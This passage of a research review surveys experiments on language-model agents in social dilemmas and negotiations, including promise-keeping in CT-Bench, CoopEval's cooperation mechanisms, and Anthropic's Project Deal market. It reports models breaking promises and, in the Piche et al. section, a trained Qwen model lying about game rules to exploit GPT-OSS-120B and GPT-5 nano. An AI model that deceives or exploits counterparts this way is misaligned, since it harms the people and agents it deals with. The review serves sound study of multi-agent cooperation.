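| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B | 10% |

The results for the two Qwen models support the capability explanation, since the larger one deviated selfishly five times as often as the smaller one. The OpenAI results support it only weakly, because GPT-5 nano deviated selfishly almost as often as GPT-5 and much more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rate of breaking its announcement in a way that helped the group but lowered its own payoff. It did so in 49% of the situations that allowed it, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Two generations of Meta's models thus tend to cooperate even when it lowers their own payoff, which suggests that training is the cause,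 though the one-shot figures average over several games.

Models of similar size also react differently to messages. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters exchange non-binding messages before playing. The messages mostly made play steadier from round to round, but the size of the effect varied substantially between models.

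Seating one GPT-5 nano with four copies of GPT-5 would be a better test of capability, because all five agents would come from the same developer. GPT-5 nano cooperated only 1.5% of the time in Affonso's games. If it ordered expensive the other 98.5% of the time here, it would average at least 1.94, just short of the guaranteed 2.00, however much more capable its partners were.

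## A strong and a weak model trading with and without contracts

In the bill-splitting game, models did not have to keep to the order they had announced. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let models turn promises into contracts that a program carries out. Without a contract, the weaker model in their unequal pair broke nearly all its promises, and the stronger one ended with almost nothing. When a program carried out the trades, both models did far better.

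### A board that neither player can cross alone

The game, CT-Bench, is based on Colored Trails, an older game for studying negotiation. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step costs one chip in the color of the square the player enters. The start and goal are green, and half of the other squares are red and half are blue. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip left over, or 0 for not reaching it.

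The cross-model games used 20 boards on which each player needs exactly two chips of the other's color. Players promise to use their chips for some of each other's later steps, but they don't decide whether to keep a promise until the partner tries to take the step.

The shortest route takes six steps, so if both players keep their promises, each ends with ten of its 16 chips and scores 70. A player who lets its partner cover two steps and then refuses to cover any in return ends with twelve chips and scores 80, while the partner is stuck and scores 0. Breaking the promise raises the player's score by 10 points and lowers the partner's by 70. If neither player covers the other's steps, both score 0.

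Each model had instructions to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. The prompt also included the best route for both players, so the models didn't have to find one themselves.

Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract, with up to eight turns to agree:

- **Executed trades.** The players agree on who pays for which squares. A separate model converts the agreement into structured terms, and both players confirm them. A program then moves the chips whenever a player enters a listed square. A player who has promised a chip and no longer has it scores 0 for the game.
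- **Trades in plain language.** The players negotiate over the same thing, but nobody writes formal terms. The separate model rereads the conversation at each step and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- **Points for finishing.** Each player promises the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal. A program transfers the points, but promises to pay for steps remain non-binding.

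### Kept and broken promises

Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which they treat as equally strong, and with Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B, which they treat as weaker. All three models date from 2025. Each pair played every board in both orders, without a contract and with each kind of contract, for 320 games in total. The table shows how many promises each model kept without a contract.

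| First mover, second mover | Kept by first mover | Kept by second mover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Haiku | 43 of 55 (78%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Haiku, GPT-4.1 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 38 of 54 (70%) |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 31 (0%) |
| Qwen, GPT-4.1 | 6 of 102 (6%) | 34 of 43 (79%) |

The average scores below are in the same order, with the first mover's score before the slash. Each average for a mixed pair comes from 20 games, so one failure to reach the goal lowers it by about 3.5 points.

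| First mover, second mover | No contract | Points for finishing | Plain-language trades | Executed trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, its copy | 60.9 each | 64.0 each | 46.8 each | 63.5 each |
| Haiku, its copy | 70.0 each | 70.0 each | 39.1 each | 65.0 each |
| Qwen, its copy | 5.8 each | 9.2 each | 42.5 each | 50.0 each |
| GPT-4.1, Haiku | 69.5 / 60.5 | 68.6 / 62.4 | 54.8 / 42.5 | 60.0 / 60.0 |
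| Haiku, GPT-4.1 | 63.0 / 70.5 | 58.2 / 69.3 | 44.5 / 29.2 | 60.8 / 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen | 0.0 / 8.0 | 0.1 / 3.9 | 22.8 / 20.2 | 54.0 / 47.2 |
| Qwen, GPT-4.1 | 51.5 / 3.2 | 34.6 / 3.9 | 53.0 / 25.8 | 65.2 / 48.5 |

When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen without a contract, it never reached the goal in 20 games. When Qwen moved first, Qwen averaged 51.5 and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2, the average GPT-4.1 would get from succeeding in only one game. Compared with playing copies of themselves, Qwen earned about 24 points more across both move orders and GPT-4.1 earned about 59 less. Qwen's gain was therefore less than half of GPT-4.1's loss, and neither model received the rest.

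Move order mattered because it affected which model had to keep its promises first. Wyse and colleagues explain that Qwen used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped cooperating when it moved first, and rejected GPT-4.1's offers when it moved second. This explanation is incomplete, since Qwen also made and broke 31 promises as second mover. GPT-4.1 seems to have cooperated conditionally. It kept 79% of its promises when Qwen moved first, but only 27% when it moved first itself and probably found out sooner that Qwen wouldn't keep its promises.

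Across all the boards in the benchmark, Qwen broke 94% of its promises to its own copies, the same share as when it moved first against GPT-4.1. Two copies of Qwen therefore left each other stranded and averaged 5.8. GPT-4.1 often kept its side of the trade, so Qwen earned much more by breaking its promises to GPT-4.1. This is similar to how the stronger models treated Llama in the bill-splitting game, except that here the weaker model defected and the stronger one cooperated.

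The strict definition of exploitation doesn't work well on these boards because a player's guaranteed payoff is 0 and no score can go lower. A model can't fall below its guarantee, however badly its partner treats it. GPT-4.1 would have earned nothing without Qwen's help anyway, and the chips it spent on Qwen were worthless unless it finished. By this definition, the outcome is only an unequal share, though an extreme one, with Qwen taking 94% of the surplus when it moved first.

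GPT-4.1 also broke about a quarter of its promises to Haiku, which kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4.1 earned 70.0 against Haiku, about 9 more than with its own copies. Haiku earned 61.8, about 8 less than with its copies, so the combined score hardly changed. Wyse and colleagues describe these pairings as scoring evenly, but the figures look like a modest transfer of payoff from Haiku to GPT-4.1.

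Reliability increased with size within two model families. In games between copies of the same model, across all the boards, Qwen-3-235B broke 39% of its promises, compared with 94% for the smaller Qwen-3-30B. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 13%, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout broke 53%. The pattern is less consistent across developers. GPT-4.1 broke 23%, while Haiku, Anthropic's budget model, broke only 1%.

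### When a program moves the chips

Executed trades raised GPT-4.1's average score against Qwen from 1.6 to 51.3 and Qwen's from 29.8 to 56.2. Qwen had broken nearly all its promises when it could, but it scored higher when it couldn't. Their combined score of about 107 was only 6 points below the sum of their benchmarks from playing copies of themselves under the same contract, but well below the maximum of 140.

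On average, GPT-4.1 scored 12 points lower with Qwen than with copies of itself, and Qwen scored 6 points higher. These averages support Wyse and colleagues' conclusion that the strong model raises the weak model's score while lowering its own. But Qwen gained only when it moved first. It scored 65.2 in those games, while it scored 50.0 with its own copies. When Qwen moved second, it scored 47.2, slightly less than with its own copies, and GPT-4.1 also scored less than with its own.

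The same contract removed GPT-4.1's advantage over Haiku. Both averaged about 60, so Haiku no longer lost points by being more reliable than its partner. Enforcement therefore protected Haiku from a model of similar strength, as it had protected GPT-4.1 from a weaker one. It did not raise Haiku's score, which was slightly below the 61.8 Haiku had averaged without a contract.

Points for finishing helped much less. In principle they could have made cooperation worthwhile, since paying for two of a partner's steps costs 10 points and a contract can promise up to 20 if the partner reaches the goal. Against GPT-4.1, Qwen scored lower under this contract than without one, and GPT-4.1 still earned almost nothing. Either the agreements offered Qwen too little or Qwen didn't respond to the incentive, in which case we shouldn't read its broken promises as calculated selfishness.

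Plain-language contracts were also binding, but they left many players stranded. On boards of this type, both kinds of trading contract covered about 1.3 squares per player on average, but each player needed help with two. Players with structured terms usually arranged the rest as they went, proposing 3.0 further deals per game. Players with plain-language contracts proposed only 1.4, and when they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time. The effect was clearest for Haiku, whose copies reliably earned 70.0 with no contract but only 39.1 with a plain-language one.

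Mistakes by the model interpreting the contracts probably don't explain this. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among the 1,155 moves the model approved, though this check would have missed any moves it wrongly refused.

Enforcement is most useful when one side has to deliver before the other. In another version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, which prevented broken promises without a contract. Six models, each playing with copies of itself, averaged 93% of the maximum combined score on the mutually dependent boards in this version.

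### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In CoopEval, presented at ICML in 2026, Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other mechanisms. They tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o are the weaker models. Every combination of agents played four dilemmas. The researchers prompted each agent to maximize its own points.

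Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. The third was the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. Each seller therefore wants to slightly undercut the other, which drives both prices down to 2. The fourth was a trust game, in which an investor chooses whether to entrust more money to a business while the business chooses whether to share its returns.

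The five newer agents almost always defected in the other three unmodified games, as they had in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Models that reason before answering defected, but so did Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning, so extra reasoning alone can't be the cause. GPT-4o was again the exception, though it contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The agents' written reasoning almost never mentioned trust or collective welfare. The instruction to maximize points may be part of the cause, as in the experiments by Pal and colleagues.

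In theory, each mechanism can make cooperation an equilibrium. The examples below use CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

With **repetition**, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. A player who defects against grim trigger gains 1 point but loses 1 in each later round, and there are four later rounds on average. The agents saw only the last three rounds, but even three rounds of punishment would lose the defector about 1.95 points on average, more than the gain.

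With **reputation**, players change partners every round but can see how each new partner behaved before. A player that defects on someone in good standing loses its own good standing, and others then defect on it. Defecting on someone in bad standing shouldn't count against a player, so applying the rule fairly also requires knowing whom the partner defected on. Tewolde and colleagues tested one version that showed only the partner's own matches and another that also showed the histories of its earlier partners.

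In **mediation**, players can delegate their move to a mediator whose rules everyone knows. A suitable mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the partner doesn't, the two earn the same. Delegating is therefore never worse than any other choice.

Under a **contract**, players attach payments to actions. Suppose a defector must pay its partner 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating earns 2 whatever the partner does, so a selfish player should always cooperate. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

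The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four dilemmas, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
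| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's matches only | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, longer histories | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

These averages assume that all six agents are equally common, and cooperation rose further when the better-scoring ones could spread.

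Every mechanism raised the payoffs of both weaker models, but their position relative to the stronger ones varied. With no mechanism, GPT-4o's payoff was 0.25 below the average of the four stronger agents. Repetition roughly halved that gap, while contracts widened it to 0.45 and mediation to 0.59. Delegating to a well-designed mediator carries no risk in the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-4o often failed to delegate and so went without the mediator's protection. Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which it recognized the best action but still randomized to stay unpredictable.

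Reputation reversed the ranking, with Qwen3-30B earning the most under both versions and GPT-4o also beating both Gemini agents. The public goods game helps explain this. In the first round, the Gemini agents contributed much more readily than the others, which free-rode at least half the time. With longer histories, the reasoning version of Gemini averaged 0.95, slightly below its guaranteed payoff of 1, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.15 and GPT-4o 1.12. This is mild exploitation in the strict sense, but this time a newer and stronger model lost to weaker ones. Longer histories didn't help. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

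Contracts worked better for the weaker models than mediation did, probably because contracts required less judgment once in place. One good proposal was often enough, and a model that signed it could then pick the action with the higher payoff. But the weaker models didn't always manage even this. In the stag hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium without a contract, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o both averaged about 3.5 out of 5 under contracts, compared with 4.9 and 4.4 respectively under repetition.

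### What the parties agree to

Enforcement makes players deliver what they agreed to, but they can still agree to poor terms. Both Gemini agents averaged more than 1 under contracts in CoopEval, so they received net payments on top of the benefits of cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did unusually badly in the public goods game. It averaged 0.85, when it could have guaranteed itself 1 by refusing to sign and keeping its endowment. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 in the same game, where full cooperation gives each player 1.5.

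Each contract applied the same payments to all players, so the payments canceled out when everyone acted alike. Claude must therefore have lost the points in matches where it acted differently from its partners under a contract it had signed. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts. The error on Claude's average is 0.62, so a few bad matches may account for the whole loss. Still, the result shows how a binding contract can transfer payoff from a stronger model to weaker ones without anyone breaking a promise.

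The form of the contract also affects how equal the terms are. Wyse and colleagues tested this on boards that Red can cross alone but Blue can't, with both players running on the same model. Executed trades raised Blue's average score by 68% compared with no contract, while Red's didn't change significantly. In nearly half of these contracts, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares, although Red had a much stronger bargaining position.

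Contracts over points were far more lopsided. Only one player was due points from the other in 39% of cases on these boards, and in 74% for the two Qwen models. In one negotiation between copies of GPT-4.1, Red opened by demanding all 20 of Blue's finishing points and settled for 18, giving no points in return. Blue still had reason to accept, because it would have scored 0 without Red's help.

Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips, goals and best routes, but only 5.1 when they couldn't. Red also benefited from speaking first, since it secured around 60% of the points even on boards where neither player had the better position.

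Both players were copies of the same model, so these differences came from position and information, not capability. A stronger model might be better at noticing that its partner depends on it, and contracts over points would give it more room to gain from that than contracts over squares would. The cross-model games can't test this because they used only boards on which GPT-4.1 and its partner depended on each other equally.

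## A model trained in social dilemmas against more advanced ones

In the experiments so far, every model played as its developer had released it. A company whose agents bargain thousands of times a day could instead train a small model on that bargaining. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, did this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters. After training, it took payoff from two newer and more capable OpenAI models.

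One of the more advanced models, GPT-OSS-120B, has roughly 17 times as many parameters as the trained model, and anyone can download it. The other, GPT-5 nano, is a closed but scaled-down model. In the 2025 abstract, the researchers claimed that trained agents can exploit "even advanced closed-source models". *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has since accepted the paper, and the abstract on co-author Juan Duque's page at Mila, the Montreal institute behind the study, refers only to "advanced models". That description is fairer, since GPT-5 nano was the only closed opponent and the researchers trained against it just once.

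### Three games

All three games last ten rounds. The prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt labels the actions A and B and doesn't name the game, so the model can't simply repeat text about the game from its training data.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind, and both players know all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. Each player requests a number of each kind, and if the two requests for a kind add up to more than ten, the game divides those items in proportion to the requests.

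Trust-and-Split uses ten coins and adds a conversation. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both request coins. Both see the hands and requests before the next round. Over time, the two players can expect to hold the winning hand equally often.

Full cooperation in Trust-and-Split means telling the truth and letting the winning hand take every coin. This earns 100 points with the winning hand and 0 with the losing one, an average of 50. A player who always requests all ten coins gets at least five, worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, so the guaranteed payoff is 27.5 on average. The same reasoning gives a guaranteed payoff of 82.5 in Split No-Comm.

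| Points per round | Guaranteed payoff | After ordinary training, against a copy | If both cooperate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 83.5 | 127.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 29.0 | 50 |

The middle column averages three training runs. After ordinary training, the model earns little or nothing beyond what it could have secured alone.

### How training leads to greed

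In reinforcement learning, a model plays many games, and an algorithm raises the probability of the moves that led to above-average scores. Piche and colleagues had the model play against itself, with each side pursuing only its own score. They compared each score with the average from other games that had the same random draws, so that lucky draws didn't count as good play.

Each side's update treats the other as a fixed part of the environment, so it doesn't account for how its own defections teach the other side to defect. Suppose the partner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability q, whatever the learner did before. Cooperating scores 3q on average and defecting scores 1 + 4q, so defecting is ahead by 1 + q. Games in which the learner happened to defect therefore score above average, and training makes defection more common. The same happens to the partner, so q falls. Both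 sides now score less than at the start, but defecting still beats cooperating by at least 1 point, so defection keeps growing more common until both sides always defect.

A partner that retaliates could stop this, because the score also counts later rounds. If the partner always returns cooperation and answers a defection by defecting in the next round with probability r, one defection gains 2 points immediately and loses 3r points on average a round later, or 2.7r after applying the game's discount factor of 0.9. Defecting therefore raises the score unless r is above about 0.74. The untrained models apparently retaliated less often than that.

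Piche and colleagues tried this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and all of them ended up greedy in all three games. But only the prisoner's dilemma clearly shows training destroying existing cooperation, since every model started there with more than 1 point per round. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy level and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and never rose above it. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still requested all the coins.

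### Exploiting a fixed opponent

To see what a trained model could do to a more advanced one, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split. Qwen did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps, or about 3,200 games at 64 games per step, it began to exploit its opponent. Qwen's reward then kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. Qwen took longer, about 150 steps, to begin exploiting GPT-5 nano. Training against GPT-5 nano took 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $300 in fees to OpenAI.

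Qwen sometimes persuaded its partner by lying about the rules. If GPT-OSS-120B held rock and Qwen held scissors, Qwen would claim that scissors beat rock, and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore request fewer coins because they were worth more to Qwen. GPT-OSS-120B accepted. In the published example, its written reasoning covers the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner is deceiving it. GPT-5 nano accepted the same kind of claim. Both models presumably know that rock beats scissors, so they seem to have accepted the claim without checking it. A model that scores higher on general benchmarks might make the same mistake.

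GPT-OSS-120B saw both hands and both requests after every round, so it had the information it needed to retaliate. But its reward kept falling as Qwen trained, so any retaliation was too weak to make exploiting it unprofitable. Unlike Qwen, it also couldn't learn from one match to the next.

Piche and colleagues plot these losses without stating final values, but the rules limit what Qwen could gain. If GPT-OSS-120B gave up every coin in every round, it would earn nothing and Qwen would average 55. That is only 5 points more than Qwen would earn from full cooperation, while GPT-OSS-120B would lose 50. Most of that loss would come from rounds in which the coins go to the player who values them less. By the strict definition, Qwen exploited GPT-OSS-120B if GPT-OSS-120B earned less than 27.5, which it could have secured by ignoring the messages and requesting everything.

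This reverses the roles in Gilboa and Samet's theorem. The more advanced model is now the fixed machine, and the less capable one learns a profitable reply to it over a few thousand practice games.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

Ordinary training fails because each learner ignores its effect on the other, so one remedy is to include that effect in the update. Earlier methods did this by simulating the partner's next learning step, but the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a method that needs less computation, from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024).

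In any round t, let A_t be the learner's advantage, meaning how far its discounted score from that round onward exceeded the average in comparable games. Let B_t be the same quantity for the partner. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the learner's move in round t more likely if A_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces A_t with

C_t = A_t + βγB_t(γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …).

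The sum in brackets measures how well earlier rounds went for the learner, with recent rounds counting more because the discount factor γ is below 1. B_t measures how well the partner does after the learner's current move. β scales the whole extra term, and if it is 0, the method reduces to ordinary training.

The extra term rests on an assumption about the partner, which is that it tends to choose moves that lead to high payoffs for itself. The learner can't choose the partner's moves, but it can affect what follows them. If an earlier round went well for the learner, it should make that round turn out well for the partner too, so that the partner has reason to repeat what it did. Multiplying the two quantities has this effect:

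| Earlier rounds, for the learner | A move that helps the partner | A move that hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Went well | becomes more likely | becomes less likely |
| Went badly | becomes less likely | becomes more likely |

In an invented case with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the partner cooperated in round one, so the learner's advantage was +2. In round two, cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the learner and +3 for the partner, so ordinary training would discourage it. The extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 2.43, where 1.8 is the learner's round-one advantage discounted by γ. This brings the total to +1.43, and the learner becomes more likely to cooperate. If the partner had defected in round one and the learner's advantage had been −2, the total would be −3.43, and the learner would become less likely to cooperate. Duque and colleagues found that small networks trained this way play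 something close to tit-for-tat.

Qwen learned much the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma it averaged 2.96 points against a copy of itself over three training runs. Two players who both defected in the last of ten rounds could average at most 2.8, so these agents can't have done that regularly. The next table gives payoffs in the other two games, with the first-named agent's payoff before the slash. Each figure averages eight training runs of 256 games each. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they are copies of Qwen that Piche and colleagues trained. The cooperators were trained to maximize both players' total score, and the defectors were trained by the ordinary method to maximize their own.

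| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment agent and its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

Against defectors, cooperators that don't retaliate fall below their guaranteed payoff by about 14 points in Split No-Comm and 10 in Trust-and-Split. The Advantage Alignment agent falls short by about 1 point or less in both games, which is normal for a conditional cooperator. In Trust-and-Split, exploiting a cooperator also gains surprisingly little over mutual cooperation. The defector earns 50.6, while two cooperators earn 49.9 each. A defector paired with its own copy earns 27.5.

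The Advantage Alignment agent seems to take advantage of cooperators, since it earns more than they do in both splitting games. Part of this may come from failed training, because two of the eight runs in each game ended in greedy play. If those two runs treated cooperators as the defectors did, the other six runs and their cooperative partners would each average about 43 points in Trust-and-Split. The same calculation for Split No-Comm still leaves the agent ahead, by about 131 to 114. That advantage is an unequal share, because the cooperators stay above 82.5.

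Piche and colleagues then repeated the attack they had used on GPT-OSS-120B. They froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new copy of Qwen against them, again in eight runs. The new copy learned to cooperate because greed didn't raise its score. Thus a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Advantage Alignment resisted an attack that had succeeded against a far larger model.

Telling an untrained Qwen to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. A learner needs its partner's advantages only during training, but a business training against a competitor's model wouldn't normally have them. When Piche and colleagues applied the settings that had worked for Qwen to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Their experiments had only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment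 Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, gives a formula for larger groups that sums the extra term over all the other players, but no one seems to have tested it on language models.

### Practice and general capability

Practice at a particular game is a separate advantage from general capability, and even a cheap model with little general capability can have it. The usual proxies for capability would not show that a model had played 3,200 games of Trust-and-Split. The released models already differed in capability and disposition, and a user can add a third difference in a few days by training a model on the game.

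It is less clear how well this training transfers to other opponents or prompts. Qwen exploited the same opponent it had trained against, and Piche and colleagues do not report testing whether the agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B could also exploit GPT-5 nano. Qwen also played under one fixed prompt, and they note that behavior can depend on the answer format a prompt requests.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to buy products from a copy of itself. Its reward was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. Before training, the model opened with offers close to its full budget. During training, it soon learned to open very low, which led to a period of deadlocks, and then learned to persuade. By the end, it extracted more surplus than frontier models over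 ten times its size, and it remained effective against stronger sellers it hadn't trained against. The software blocked sellers from agreeing to a price below cost, so this buyer couldn't profit from the kind of blunder that Qwen exploited in Trust-and-Split.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers and tested each version in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it had never met, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They scored sellers on a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract:

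| Seller | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2.3B, trained | 0.460 |
| Gemma 4.5B, trained | 0.518 |
| Gemma 12B, untrained | 0.525 |
| Gemma 12B, trained | 0.601 |
| Gemma 31B, trained | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.504 |

Training can make up for some difference in size. It raised the 4.5B model from about 0.43 to the level of the two frontier models. But the 12B model was already at that level before training, so its final lead isn't due to training alone. Size still mattered, since the trained 2.3B model scored below the untrained 12B model.

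Tabacof and Joglekar also found a skill that carried over poorly. They trained one more version of the 2.3B model at a much higher learning rate, using GPT models as buyers. Its average score rose, but it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. For the other 2.3B versions, this gap was at most 0.079. An operator who looked only at the average would have missed the gap, but with only one buyer per family, it could be due to a peculiarity of either buyer.

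Neither bargaining study is a pure social dilemma, because a lower price mostly moves money from seller to buyer. But they show that training works even when models write freely and negotiate over many turns instead of choosing from a small set of actions. Trust-and-Split supports this, since exploitation there used free-form messages. Models can also learn to defend themselves in such settings. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models that had previously moved toward whatever the other side offered learned to reject bad offers, explain why and propose alternatives.

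Reasoning could matter more than the range of actions. Both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, and they might have detected that their partner had the rules of rock-paper-scissors backwards if they had reasoned more. Models can learn about an opponent by reasoning during play. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) followed a model through repeated prisoner's dilemmas against fixed strategies that the prompt never named. In one match against a player that always cooperated, the model identified that strategy in its written reasoning and then became much more likely to defect. A stronger model that reasons at length may therefore be harder to fool, but it could also learn to exploit a cooperative partner within a single match, with no training on the game.

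## Claude Opus and Claude Haiku bargaining over real goods

Either side in a price negotiation can refuse a deal, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma can't stop its partner from defecting. Suppose the owner of an old bike won't sell it for less than $30, and a buyer would pay up to $80. A trade creates a surplus of $50, and the price determines how it is divided. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer $42. A seller with a weak agent may get the lower price but is still better off than with no deal, so the split is unequal but not exploitative. Every dollar the seller loses also goes to the buyer, whereas defecting on a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma reduces the players' combined payoff.

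A weak agent can do more damage than this by failing to close a deal that would have benefited both sides, or by misjudging its own limit and selling the bike for $20. Selling below the limit leaves the owner worse off than not selling, much like cooperating with a constant defector.

### Four markets in one office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer's answers went into the system prompt of the agent that represented them, and each agent had $100 to spend.

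The agents traded on the company's Slack. A program gave them turns at random, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, and their owners could not intervene or approve deals.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. Participants answered a survey before learning which market was real and that the models had differed.

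Random assignment of models to people is the main strength of this design. Outside an experiment, people who pay for a better agent may also own more desirable goods or set different prices. In this experiment, the same people also took part in every market, and both models came from the same developer.

### What the better model was worth

Participants completed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did, a large difference given that the average participant completed fewer than six deals per market. Opus was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

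The extra deals Opus agents closed may mostly be ones that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, so they don't show that Opus increased trade overall. The four markets had 782 deals in total, 186 of them in the real market, which was all-Opus. Unless the second all-Opus market had more than 205 deals, the two mixed markets together had at least as many as the two all-Opus ones.

Opus also got better prices for the same goods. Across the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, let several buyers bid the price up, and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. A broken folding bike, with the same owner and buyer in both markets, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

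Those comparisons ignore which model was buying. To separate the two roles, Anthropic used all 782 deals and compared each item's price with the prices of the same item in other markets. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was $20.05, so these effects are about 13% and 12% of a typical sale. If the two effects simply add up, they imply the following prices:

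| Seller | Buyer | Price compared with two Opus agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | – |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.45 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.68 lower |
| Haiku | Haiku | $0.23 lower |

Two Haiku agents would agree on almost the same price as two Opus agents, but the price shifts when a Haiku agent bargains with an Opus agent.

The raw averages suggest a larger effect. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. But the two groups of deals involved different goods, so a few expensive purchases could have raised the Haiku average even if Haiku agents bargained well. Prices were uneven enough for this to happen, since the median was only $12.00. Comparing prices for the same item removes this problem and shrinks the estimate by more than half.

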